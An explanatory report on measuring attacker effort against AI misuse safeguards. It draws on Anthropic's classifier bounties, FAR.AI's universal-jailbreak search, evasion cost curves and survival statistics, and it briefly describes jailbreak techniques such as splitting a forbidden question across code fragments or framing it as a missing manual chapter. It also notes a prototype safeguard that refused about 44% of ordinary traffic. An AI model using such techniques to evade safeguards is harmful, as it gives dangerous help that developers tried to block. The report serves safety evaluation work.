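# Estimating attacker effort between periodic evaluations of AI safeguards

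## What a safeguard evaluation shows, and what it leaves open until the next one

A safeguard evaluation tests how hard it is to get harmful help from an AI system whose developer has tried to prevent it. Developers and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute commonly run these tests in rounds. A group of people attacks the system for days or weeks, a grader scores what they got from it, and the developer relies on the result until the next round. The result therefore describes a limited attack at a particular time, but the system remains available to people who may try harder and may do so months later.

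### Safeguards and jailbreaks

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. Some block harmful answers within the system, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses all three kinds. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses separate programs called classifiers to screen each request and response. It checks users' identities to make it hard for a banned user to return under a new name. It also pays for reports of working attacks and retrains its defences every 24 hours on the attacks it has learned of.

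A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a system to give help its safeguards should block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one type from tests at the AI developer Anthropic. Attackers scattered a forbidden question across a piece of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it, so the classifier screening the request received only harmless fragments.

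A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next. Most evaluations look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an earlier Anthropic paper. They worry most about people without scientific training, who need help at many steps of a long process and cannot check whether an answer is right. A single answer does little for such a person, but a method that works reliably across the whole subject in effect removes the safeguards.

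Studies differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Clymer and colleagues require a method that makes the model answer as it would with unrestricted access. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies' models by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. Cunningham and colleagues gave their attackers eight requests and counted both the attacks that got answers to more than five, which they call high-risk vulnerabilities, and those that got answers to all eight. For one of their systems, they found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no attack that got answers to all eight requests. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

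### A round, from the list of requests to the grade

In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues describe, a safeguard evaluation starts with a list of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write the list and try to cover each stage of the path to harm in the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards, which could otherwise tune its defences to the test. Giving real weapons questions to a large group of testers is itself risky, so a developer may substitute milder ones, but must then show that the safeguards apply just as strictly to the substitutes.

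A red team of people or programs then attacks the safeguards and reports what works. Clymer and colleagues assume a fairly weak adversary, a lone individual with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Their red team should be better than that person in every relevant respect. They reason that if such a team struggles, a novice will struggle more. The developer hires for skill at evading safeguards, pays large bonuses for success, and avoids testers who own shares in the company, because those testers would profit from a model that passes. Testers may word and order their requests however they like, and may use whatever an attacker could, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

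Grading needs a standard of harm. Sharma and colleagues put each request to a model without safeguards and used its answers to generate a rubric, a checklist of the key information. A language model then counted how much of the checklist appeared in the answers attackers obtained. An answer passed if it reached half the unguarded model's score. The standard can be harder to set in computer security, where the same code may protect a network or break into it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they begin, and to score the request separately from the response.

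Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, and about 183 took an active part. The participants tried to get answers to ten requests on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics, for a bounty of up to $15,000 per report. They sent in 113 reports. None got all ten requests answered at half the detail of the unguarded model, so Sharma and colleagues reported no universal jailbreak. Nine reports got more than six requests answered, so a developer who had required only seven answers would have recorded nine successes from the same attacks. When the graders required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report got more than five requests answered.

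Many of the best-scoring attackers in this round exploited the grading more than the safeguards. They reworded dangerous questions until these were nearly innocent, or drew out answers so long that they hit checklist items by sheer volume. The nine reports therefore probably overstate what an attacker could have used. A potentially more serious error is that the result could overstate how well a deployed system would resist attack. The system tested was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which Sharma and colleagues themselves call impractical, and a milder version that customers would accept may not be as resistant. Clymer and colleagues therefore argue separately, with separate evidence, that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those deployed.

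### Harder attacks and later attacks

A made-up example illustrates the remaining gap. A developer gives ten testers 40 hours each to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that gets usable answers to most of the requests on the list. Three testers succeed, after 12, 25 and 36 hours. The other seven find none in their 40 hours. The next round is six months away.

The developer now knows that some skilled people can break this version of the safeguards within a working week and that others cannot. The seven who did not succeed within 40 hours might have needed 41 hours or 4,000, or might never have succeeded, and the developer can't tell which from the data.

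Suppose someone with 400 hours attacks the same system the morning after the evaluation round closes. The safeguards and the known attack methods haven't changed, so the only unknown is what happens beyond the range of effort the developer tested. Estimating that requires extrapolating along effort, which may be measured in hours, attempts or money.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that participants in their bounty programme had sent 569,000 queries to a system with two stages of classifiers, and nobody had found a jailbreak that answered all eight requests. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with "substantial effort and automated tools". This is good evidence that a system that withstands one level of effort can fail at a higher one, but poor evidence of how much higher, because the footnote doesn't give the hours spent and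 the experts also differed from the bounty participants in skill and tools.

Attacker skill alone can greatly change the result. Timm and colleagues built attacks by combining known techniques, first at random and then under expert guidance. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, they found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations and 385 among 500 expert-guided ones. The counts for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were 18 and 231. Neither method found any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues give only a lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak for those two models, and say the result does not guarantee security. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often more powerful and more expensive, so a richer attacker would have options that they did not test.

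An attacker with the same skill and budget as the ten testers might spend the same 40 hours, but five months after the round. Using the old result to estimate their chances is extrapolation along calendar time. More testing on the original date would not have shown whether the old result still applies, because the world has changed since. The Timm results, for example, describe the models as they stood in the week of 13 July 2026.

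The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because safeguards that suffice at release may no longer suffice as new jailbreaks develop. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers who had finished in January using only published methods would not have had it. Release also brings in far more people than any red team contains, and Clymer and colleagues point out that many of them need not have a harmful purpose. A hobbyist might find a universal jailbreak and post it, and a dangerous person who could never have found it could then copy it. Even though the safeguards had not changed, evading them would take that person a web search instead of weeks of work.

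Safeguards can also get stronger over time, as developers repair holes and improve their classifiers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of the institute's staff, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. These figures compare older models with newer ones, so they show that developers can make safeguards much stronger between releases, but they don't measure how well one deployed system holds up over six months. The institute also reports that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

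In practice the two extrapolations overlap, because attackers' effort accumulates over time. During six months of deployment, strangers will spend hours on the system, and some of that effort will exceed anything the red team did. Separating the two is still useful because they call for different remedies. If the fictional developer gave the ten testers 400 hours each, it would learn much more about determined attackers but almost nothing about how the safeguards will perform next spring. Repeating the 40-hour test every month would keep the result current, but it still wouldn't show what attackers could do with more than 40 hours.

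### The case against testing in rounds

Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer should process the results of a safeguard evaluation. Each member of the red team produces an evasion cost curve, which plots harmful requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. The developer pools these curves and extends them into a smooth trendline, which is an input to a model of real-world risk. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues warn that a developer who evaluates periodically has to care about the details of the extension, because the estimate must hold, or at least not understate the risk, until the next evaluation. They write that more conservative methods suit that case better. An estimate is conservative if its error is likely to overstate the risk.

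Extrapolating is hard even for a developer that tests all the time, so they consider continuous evaluation "the correct approach in general", and suggest it could take the form of a bug bounty that pays for reported jailbreaks. Their own argument needs the evaluations to bound the risk one month ahead, because the hypothetical developer allows itself a month, a figure they call arbitrary, to fix a problem or restrict access. Whatever the right figure is, a developer with fresh results every day has to look ahead only as far as its own response time. The fictional developer with six months between rounds has to look ahead for most of those six months before it learns that something is wrong, unless some other signal reaches it first.

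This preference is a judgement, and Clymer and colleagues offer no experiment comparing the two ways of testing. They also don't specify which extrapolation methods are conservative enough for a developer that tests in rounds. The AI Security Institute, where three of the six authors worked, has taken a similar position. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) favours a continuous signal of risk on the grounds that new evasion methods will emerge during deployment and more people will attempt them. Three months earlier, the institute's principles had asked only for "regular" reassessment, without specifying an interval.

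Much of the public evidence still comes from separate rounds of testing. The two Anthropic papers report campaigns against particular systems, and Timm and colleagues plan to update their comparison when new models come out, regardless of how old the last test is. Anyone who relies on such results has to extrapolate from them, and assuming the worst also has drawbacks. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A developer that treated its safeguards as broken from the day after each round would never understate the risk, but it would make no use of the round's results.

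## How attacker effort is measured in a red-team exercise

Any extrapolation from an evaluation round starts from a figure for the effort the testers spent. Computer security researchers looked for such a figure in the early 1990s, when official ratings mostly described the protections built into a system and didn't show how it would behave under attack. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed borrowing from reliability engineering, which measures how a machine or program performs in use, for example by its probability of running for a given time without failing.

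### Effort in place of time

In this analogy a security breach corresponds to a failure, but time has no obvious counterpart. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, but that is no evidence that it would resist an attack. Littlewood and colleagues therefore count the effort that attackers expend. Effort here includes money, elapsed time, the attacker's experience and ability, work done away from the target, such as practising on a different system, and even a bribe, which an attacker pays all at once.

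E is the effort needed to achieve the next breach. Nobody knows E in advance, so a security function describes it: R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. The hazard rate is h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E. It is roughly the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds, given that all the effort so far has failed.

In the earlier example of ten testers with 40 hours each, three succeeded, after 12, 25 and 36 hours. The simplest estimate of R therefore falls to 0.9 at 12 hours, 0.8 at 25 and 0.7 at 36, and stays at 0.7 until 40. The data provide no estimate beyond 40 hours.

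The owner of a system usually wants to know how secure it will be over a period of time, such as the next year. Littlewood and colleagues separate how breaches depend on effort from how much effort attackers bring as time passes. They study only the first, partly because the second is hard to observe and varies with the setting. A red-team exercise can likewise measure how safeguards hold up under a given amount of effort, but not how much effort real attackers will put into breaking them before the next exercise.

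Littlewood and colleagues also saw that attackers learn. Someone who has tried half of all possible passwords without success knows that those don't work, and she could sell that knowledge to another attacker, who would then need less effort. Attackers also give up on exhausted ideas and invent attacks that the owner never imagined. The chance of success per unit of effort may therefore change during an attack. Littlewood and colleagues call their proposal tentative and wanted experiments to find out how that chance changes.

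*On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) describes a pilot experiment to test whether researchers could collect data on attacker effort. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments on the problems of measuring effort and reward. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to build a hypothesis about typical attackers. In one experiment, described in *Security intrusion process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded the students' actions.

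"A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior" (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) presents a hypothesis that divides an attack into a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks and a phase of innovative attacks. Under this hypothesis, breaches during the learning phase are rare and mostly due to luck. If this is right, a tester who has already learned elsewhere will need fewer recorded hours than one who starts from nothing. The evidence comes from students attacking a computer network in the 1990s, so the details may not carry over to language models, but anyone timing an attack has to decide when to start counting hours.

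### Building an evasion cost curve

Clymer and colleagues measure effort as the time a tester spends evading safeguards. To measure success, a grader scores each response from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). Testers see their scores and may try again, at most once every five minutes. When a score is high enough, they move on to another request.

This feedback makes the task easier than a real attack, in which a novice might discover a wrong answer only after a failed experiment. Clymer and colleagues also consider a more realistic version, in which testers incur a heavy penalty for each wrong submission, and a more cautious one, in which they know the correct answers from the start. The choice of version can change the measured hours even if the safeguards stay the same.

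A tester's evasion cost curve plots requests fulfilled against time spent, and its shape can matter as much as its end point. Suppose two testers each fulfil 20 requests in 40 hours. The first fulfils none for 38 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and uses it on all 20. The second needs a new trick every two hours and gets one answer from each. Given another 40 hours, the second might fulfil 20 more requests, while the first could fulfil nearly as many as she had time to type.

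If the developer kept banning testers' accounts during the exercise, testers would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open in the main evaluation. To give testers a reason to avoid detection, they tell them when a ban would have occurred and add time to their scores.

A separate ban evaluation determines how much time to add. Another red team tries to get around the identity checks that stop a banned user from opening a new account. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use themselves. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks. (Clymer and colleagues also allow for a separate test of rapid patching.)

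The added time can make up most of the measured effort. Suppose a tester works for 12 hours and would have incurred three bans, and the ban evaluation estimates that getting a new account takes 10 hours. The curve then shows 42 hours, 30 of which come from the other team's estimate. If real attackers can get a new account in one hour, the correct figure is 15. A mistake in the ban evaluation could therefore undo much of the caution in the main evaluation.

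The developer then combines the adjusted curves and extends them into a smooth function. For any amount of time spent, this function gives a probability distribution over the number of requests fulfilled. Clymer and colleagues feed the function into an uplift model, which estimates how much the AI system adds to the risk of serious harm. They write E(r) for the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, and Q for the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded model. Making r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them.

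For example, 60 requests at three a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for all 60 takes another 30 days, the model assumes that an attacker's chance of success on day 50 is the same as it would have been on day 20 without safeguards. The developer can then ask how many people would keep going for 50 days. Time is a good measure of effort here because evasion time adds directly to the length of the attacker's project. But this calculation assumes that safeguards hinder attackers only by taking up their time, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think the developer can make all of them conservative.

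### Making testers a cautious stand-in for attackers

The curves overstate the risk from novices only if the testers do better than novices would. Clymer and colleagues would hire skilled contractors and also recruit participants from a public competition, since a more varied group should produce a wider range of attacks. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while competition participants are paid only for fulfilled requests. To keep contractors from getting bored and putting in less effort, the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest.

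Testers should also know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will. If the developer plans to publish a description of them at launch, the testers need to see it beforehand. The developer must not train the safeguards on the testers' queries, except through the same patching that deployed systems receive. Otherwise, the safeguards could become good at stopping these testers but not other attackers.

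Letting testers choose their requests also makes the estimate more cautious, because a tester can pick the easiest requests on the list, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. In the first bounty run by Sharma and colleagues, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Clymer and colleagues consider giving testers requests in random order instead, but warn that this might be too lenient if a real attacker's order were easier.

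This evidence suggests that the testers are better than novices on average, but it doesn't show that they are better than every attacker. The pay may also not motivate them to do their best work. Sharma and colleagues paid participants once answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

### Anthropic's first bounty and public demonstration

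Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people from 800 applications, most of which they scored with a language model for effort, skill and ethics. Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak AI systems before. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 participants as active, each of whom had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Participants knew how the defences fitted together, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report one time after learning which answers had passed.

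The programme lasted two months, took an estimated 4,720 hours of red-team work and paid out $95,000. No participant got all ten questions answered in a single report. Sharma and colleagues also pooled each person's reports, since a real attacker could combine several methods. Even then, nobody got more than six questions answered in the full detail an unguarded model would give.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers, so they did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a developer estimating the effort needed to break a deployed system should count such a success, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of it.

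The 4,720 hours were spread over 183 people, an average of about 26 hours each. The bounty therefore tested many fairly short efforts, and it provides much less evidence about one person working for a thousand hours.

Anthropic followed the bounty with a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post on the classifiers (February 2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the post shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that the participant count excludes anyone who failed it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

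Anthropic announced the prizes on 5 February, two days after the demonstration began, so the incentive to work on the problem changed partway through. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automated grader gave participants quick feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. In deployment, Anthropic could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. These differences make the result a more cautious estimate of the effort a real attack would take.

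The hour totals don't show that the demonstration's safeguards were weaker than the earlier ones, even though they were broken within 3,700 hours and the earlier ones withstood 4,720. The two exercises differed in subject, questions, participants and feedback, and the hours are uncertain.

### Turning activity logs into hours

Anthropic's logs record when a participant sends a query, but not whether the participant is thinking or taking a break between queries. Sharma and colleagues divided time into fixed-length intervals, called buckets, and treated a participant as working throughout any bucket with at least one query. They estimated the hours worked by multiplying the number of these active buckets by the bucket length.

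The estimate depends heavily on the bucket length. If someone sends queries at 10:01, 10:03 and 10:40, then with 15-minute buckets starting on the hour, two buckets are active and the estimate is 30 minutes. With five-minute buckets, two are still active, but the estimate is only 10 minutes.

Sharma and colleagues asked participants how many hours they had worked and paid them $50 for answering, whatever figure they gave. They received 69 responses and chose the bucket length that brought the log-based total closest to the reported total. Work away from the system therefore affects the estimate only indirectly, through what respondents remembered and included in their answers.

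They measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap, resampling the survey responses 100,000 times and recalculating the total each time. They then tested this method on 1,000 random splits of the respondents, each time fitting the bucket length to 45 of them and predicting the total hours of the other 24. A plain 90% range from the bootstrap was far too narrow. To capture the reported total in 90% of the tests, they had to use a range from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the recalculated totals. The corrected range for the whole programme is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the paper's headline claim is the more cautious "over 3,000".

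Even the wide range covers only part of the error, because the hours used to check the method were also self-reported. The range reflects how well the logs predict the hours people reported, which may differ from the hours they worked. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to systematic overestimation. If respondents overstated their hours by half, the true total would be about 3,100 hours rather than 4,700. An error in this direction is dangerous because it makes the safeguards look harder to break. Automated queries were a smaller concern, since removing those sent too fast for a person to have typed changed the mean estimate by less than 150 hours.

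### The 2026 tests

Cunningham and colleagues ran the same kind of bounty against four later systems, with eight questions each time and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of the eight questions answered at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Time to find |
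|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 27 hours on average, for the four that answered all eight |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 100 hours, for the one that answered all eight |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 30 hours |

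Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, which Cunningham and colleagues designed for everyday use. They present it as the most robust of the four systems, mainly because it had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query. They prefer this rate to a count of vulnerabilities because the amount of testing varied widely between systems. The ranking is fragile, though, because one more success against the production system would have doubled its rate to about 0.0101, higher than the rates for the single classifier and the two classifiers in sequence.

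Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions for the last two systems. They replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, and stopped charging queries against a limited credit. They also raised the reward for universal attacks and cut it for less complete ones. Free queries could lower the vulnerability rate by encouraging people to send more of them, and smaller rewards for partial attacks could reduce the number reported. Better guidance could raise the rate. Nobody can use the published figures to separate these effects from the strength of the safeguards.

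The times in the table come from participants who succeeded, so they omit the hours of everyone who failed. In the ten-tester example, the three successful testers took 24 hours on average. But if each of them stopped on finding a jailbreak, the whole group spent 353 hours, or about 118 hours per success. For the production system, the corresponding figures are 30 hours per successful tester and 1,736 group hours per success. A developer who treats 1,736 hours as the effort one attacker needs is including the hours of other testers.

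### Hours, attempts and money

Hours are the natural unit for a model like that of Clymer and colleagues, because they can be added to the time spent on the rest of an attacker's project. But hours don't account for differences in productivity. A tester may spend a day writing a program to generate attacks and then leave it running for a week, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as one day of effort or eight. Hours also don't account for earlier learning, as the three-phase hypothesis of Jonsson and Olovsson would predict.

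Developers can count attempts directly from their logs rather than relying on participants' memory, but they must decide which attempts to include. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes. Attempts are also a poor measure of human work. The figures for the production system imply about 114 queries an hour, or nearly two a minute. A single attempt may follow an afternoon of planning or be one of thousands sent by a script. Each attempt also takes less effort in a test that leaves accounts open than in a deployed system that bans suspicious users.

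Money can put labour, computing and purchased accounts on one scale, and Timm and colleagues use it for their lower bounds. It also suits attackers who buy what they can't make, since the buyer of a working $500 jailbreak doesn't need to care whether it took 30 hours or 3,000 to find. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore monitors black markets and buys jailbreaks when their price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. But money is a poor measure of effort by people who work for free, as many attackers may do out of curiosity or for reputation.

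Bounty payments show what the defender spent on reports, which may be well above or below what an attacker would spend on a jailbreak. Anthropic's first programme paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, but the participants were working partly for the chance of a much larger prize. Hiring people of the same skill for the same number of hours could cost far more.

Effort figures from different teams are not directly comparable, whatever the unit. The UK AI Security Institute reports hours of expert work, whereas Anthropic's totals combine the hours of large groups with mixed experience. Team size matters too, because ten people working 40 hours each may get different results from one person working 400. The ten bring more ideas, but each has to learn the system, and they will repeat one another's failures if they don't share their findings. The one person has longer to get past the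 standard attacks and invent something new. An hours figure can therefore be used in an extrapolation only if the developer also records who spent the hours, what tools and feedback they had, whether they worked together, and what counted as success.

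## What can be concluded from few or no successful attacks

Seven of the ten testers in the made-up round worked for 40 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Statisticians call these results censored observations. The test ended before these testers succeeded, so the developer knows only that each would have needed more than 40 hours. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

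The 24-hour average covers only the three testers who succeeded and leaves out the seven who had not succeeded by hour 40. Such an average can make a strong system look weak. If only one tester in ten had succeeded, after 5 hours, the average would be 5 hours, even though nine had failed. Counting the seven as if they had succeeded at hour 40 gives an average of 35.3 hours, which is still too low because all seven would have needed longer.

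### The survival curve

A survival curve is the same as the security function of Littlewood and colleagues. The standard way to estimate it, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each tester for as long as she was working. The curve starts at 1, and at each success it is multiplied by the fraction of testers still at work who did not succeed at that point. Of ten testers, one succeeded at 12 hours, another at 25 hours, and a third at 36 hours, so the curve ends at 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 0.7. A simple count gives the same figure because everyone who failed stopped at the same time.

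Suppose instead that one of the seven had quit after 20 hours. She would count only for the hours she worked, so eight people would have been working at the second success and seven at the third. The curve would then end at 9/10 × 7/8 × 6/7, or 0.675.

This calculation assumes that testers' reasons for stopping have nothing to do with how close they were to succeeding. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which estimates how many answers a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one, designs its stopping rule to meet this condition. A red team can't always do the same. If testers quit because they are stuck, the stronger ones remain, so the curve falls faster than it would have for the whole group and overstates the risk. If a tester finds a jailbreak, keeps it to sell and drops out, the developer records the success as a censored attempt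 and understates the risk, which is the more dangerous error.

Ten people are also a small sample. If 61% of all such testers could succeed within 40 hours, a group of ten would have three or fewer successes 5% of the time. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true share is no higher than 61%.

A developer can also summarise the curve using only the first 40 hours. The 35.3 hours was too low as a mean, but it is correct as a restricted mean, which is the average time testers spend when they stop at success or at 40 hours, whichever comes first. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) uses a related measure for AI agents, which are models that can operate tools. Its automated attacker writes a plan for reaching a harmful goal in stages and pursues it for up to ten turns of conversation. If the plan fails, the attacker tries another, up to ten plans for each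 of 176 prompts. If all ten fail, the prompt is censored.

Talokar and colleagues then add up the cumulative share of prompts broken after each of the ten plans. If attacks succeed on 60% of prompts against each of two agents, always at the first plan for one and always at the tenth for the other, the attack success rates are equal but the totals are 6.0 and 0.6. The measure is useful for comparing systems attacked with the same budget, but it doesn't show what an eleventh plan would achieve.

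### A mean effort and its lower bound

To estimate the mean effort, the developer has to assume something about the hours nobody tested. The simplest assumption is that every hour of testing has the same chance of success, regardless of who is testing and how long they have been trying. The developer can then pool everyone's hours. Three successes in the group's 353 hours (12 + 25 + 36 + 7 × 40) give a success rate of 0.0085 per hour, and the earlier figure of about 118 hours per success is then an estimate of the mean effort.

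With so few successes, the true mean could be much lower. Under a constant rate, the number of successes in a fixed amount of testing follows the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of three or fewer is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

This probability falls to 5% when m is about 7.75. A larger m would make a result as low as three less likely, so the developer takes 7.75 as the highest expected number compatible with the round. Dividing 353 hours by 7.75 gives about 45 hours, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the mean effort. The calculation treats the 353 hours as fixed in advance. This is an approximation because the total depended on when testers succeeded. The corresponding upper bound is about 430 hours, almost ten times the lower bound.

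Attackers can succeed well before the mean time of 45 hours. If they succeed at a constant rate with that mean, about 20% would do so in their first 10 hours and 58% within 40. The 58% is close to the 61% limit that the developer could calculate without assuming a constant rate, so the assumption makes little difference within the range she tested.

Beyond that range it makes a large difference. If the mean time to success is 118 hours, 97% of testers would succeed within 400 hours. If instead only three in ten testers have the necessary skill and the rest would never succeed, the figure is 30%. The round's results are compatible with both possibilities.

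### When nobody succeeds

If no tester succeeds, dividing hours by successes gives no usable answer, but we can still calculate a lower bound on effort. If the success rate is r per hour, the chance of no success in T hours is about e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives rT = ln 20, or about 3. So with 95% confidence, the success rate is at most 3/T, a result statisticians call the rule of three, and the mean effort per success is at least T/3 hours.

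If all ten testers failed for 40 hours each, the resulting 400 hours without a success would support a mean of at least 133 hours. That's only slightly above the best estimate of 118 hours from the round with three successes. A developer who wants to claim a mean of at least 1,000 hours needs 3,000 hours without a success, or 75 testers working 40 hours each.

With one success instead of none, the highest expected number of successes compatible with the result rises from 3.0 to 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If the rate is constant, the mean effort per such vulnerability is at least about 370 hours, well below the 1,736 obtained by dividing hours by successes. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions, so the lower bound for that harder goal is about 580 hours.

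Anthropic's first bounty on its Constitutional Classifiers provides a rough check on this reasoning. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 3,000 hours, by a cautious estimate of the time spent. By the rule of three, the upper limit is then one success per 1,000 hours, or 3.7 expected successes in the 3,700 hours of the public demonstration that followed. The demonstration had four successes, which is compatible with that limit because an expected number of 3.7 produces four or more about half the time.

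The system, the questions and the testers had all changed, so this agreement doesn't validate the rule. It does illustrate how little a clean result rules out. Finding none in 3,000 hours gave no statistical grounds for expecting none in the next 3,000.

The demonstration also casts doubt on the assumption of a constant rate. All four participants finished on the sixth or seventh day. If they had spread their hours evenly over the seven days and each hour had the same chance of success, there would have been less than a 1% chance of all four successes falling in the last two days. Participants had to answer eight questions and could learn as they went, so success was probably more likely in later hours than in early ones. A rule that treats all hours as equal may understate what a patient attacker can do.

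### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three to money in their July 2026 tests for FAR.AI. They began with 67 techniques ("primitives"), mostly adapted from publications, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as asking the model to fill in the missing chapter of an invented technical manual. The others add a persona, encode the text or add a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

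They drew 1,000 candidates at random from this space, spread evenly over the core strategies. One experienced red-teamer wrote another 500, pairing each core strategy with additions that tended to work in practice. All the candidates were static, meaning that the attacker didn't adjust the wording to the model's replies.

The full test contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Running every candidate on all of them would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A candidate first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set. They called candidates that passed the last stage "universal jailbreaks". Automated graders scored each answer for helpfulness, relevance and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained.

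The headline costs are simple averages, money spent divided by jailbreaks found: $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro under random search. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find it. This attacker draws candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, discards those that work on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 103. That number is large enough to distinguish a method that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker method and a 20% chance of missing the stronger one. The estimated cost is

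c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × V/W × D.

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, and V is the number of candidates in the pool. W is the number of those candidates the attacker could expect to confirm as universal, discounted for candidates with middling success rates. D is a correction for near-duplicates, explained below. In a made-up case with 1,000 candidates and W = 20, the attacker works through 50 candidates on average. If a tenth of candidates pass the screen, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, or 875 in all. At 10 cents an attempt, with no near-duplicates, the search costs about $88.

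| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

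The choice of definition can change these figures greatly. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the simple average, $24, as the cost for Grok's cyber domain. The careful attacker in the table pays $206, and one who skips the screen and tests every candidate 103 times pays $954. The models ranked the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices.

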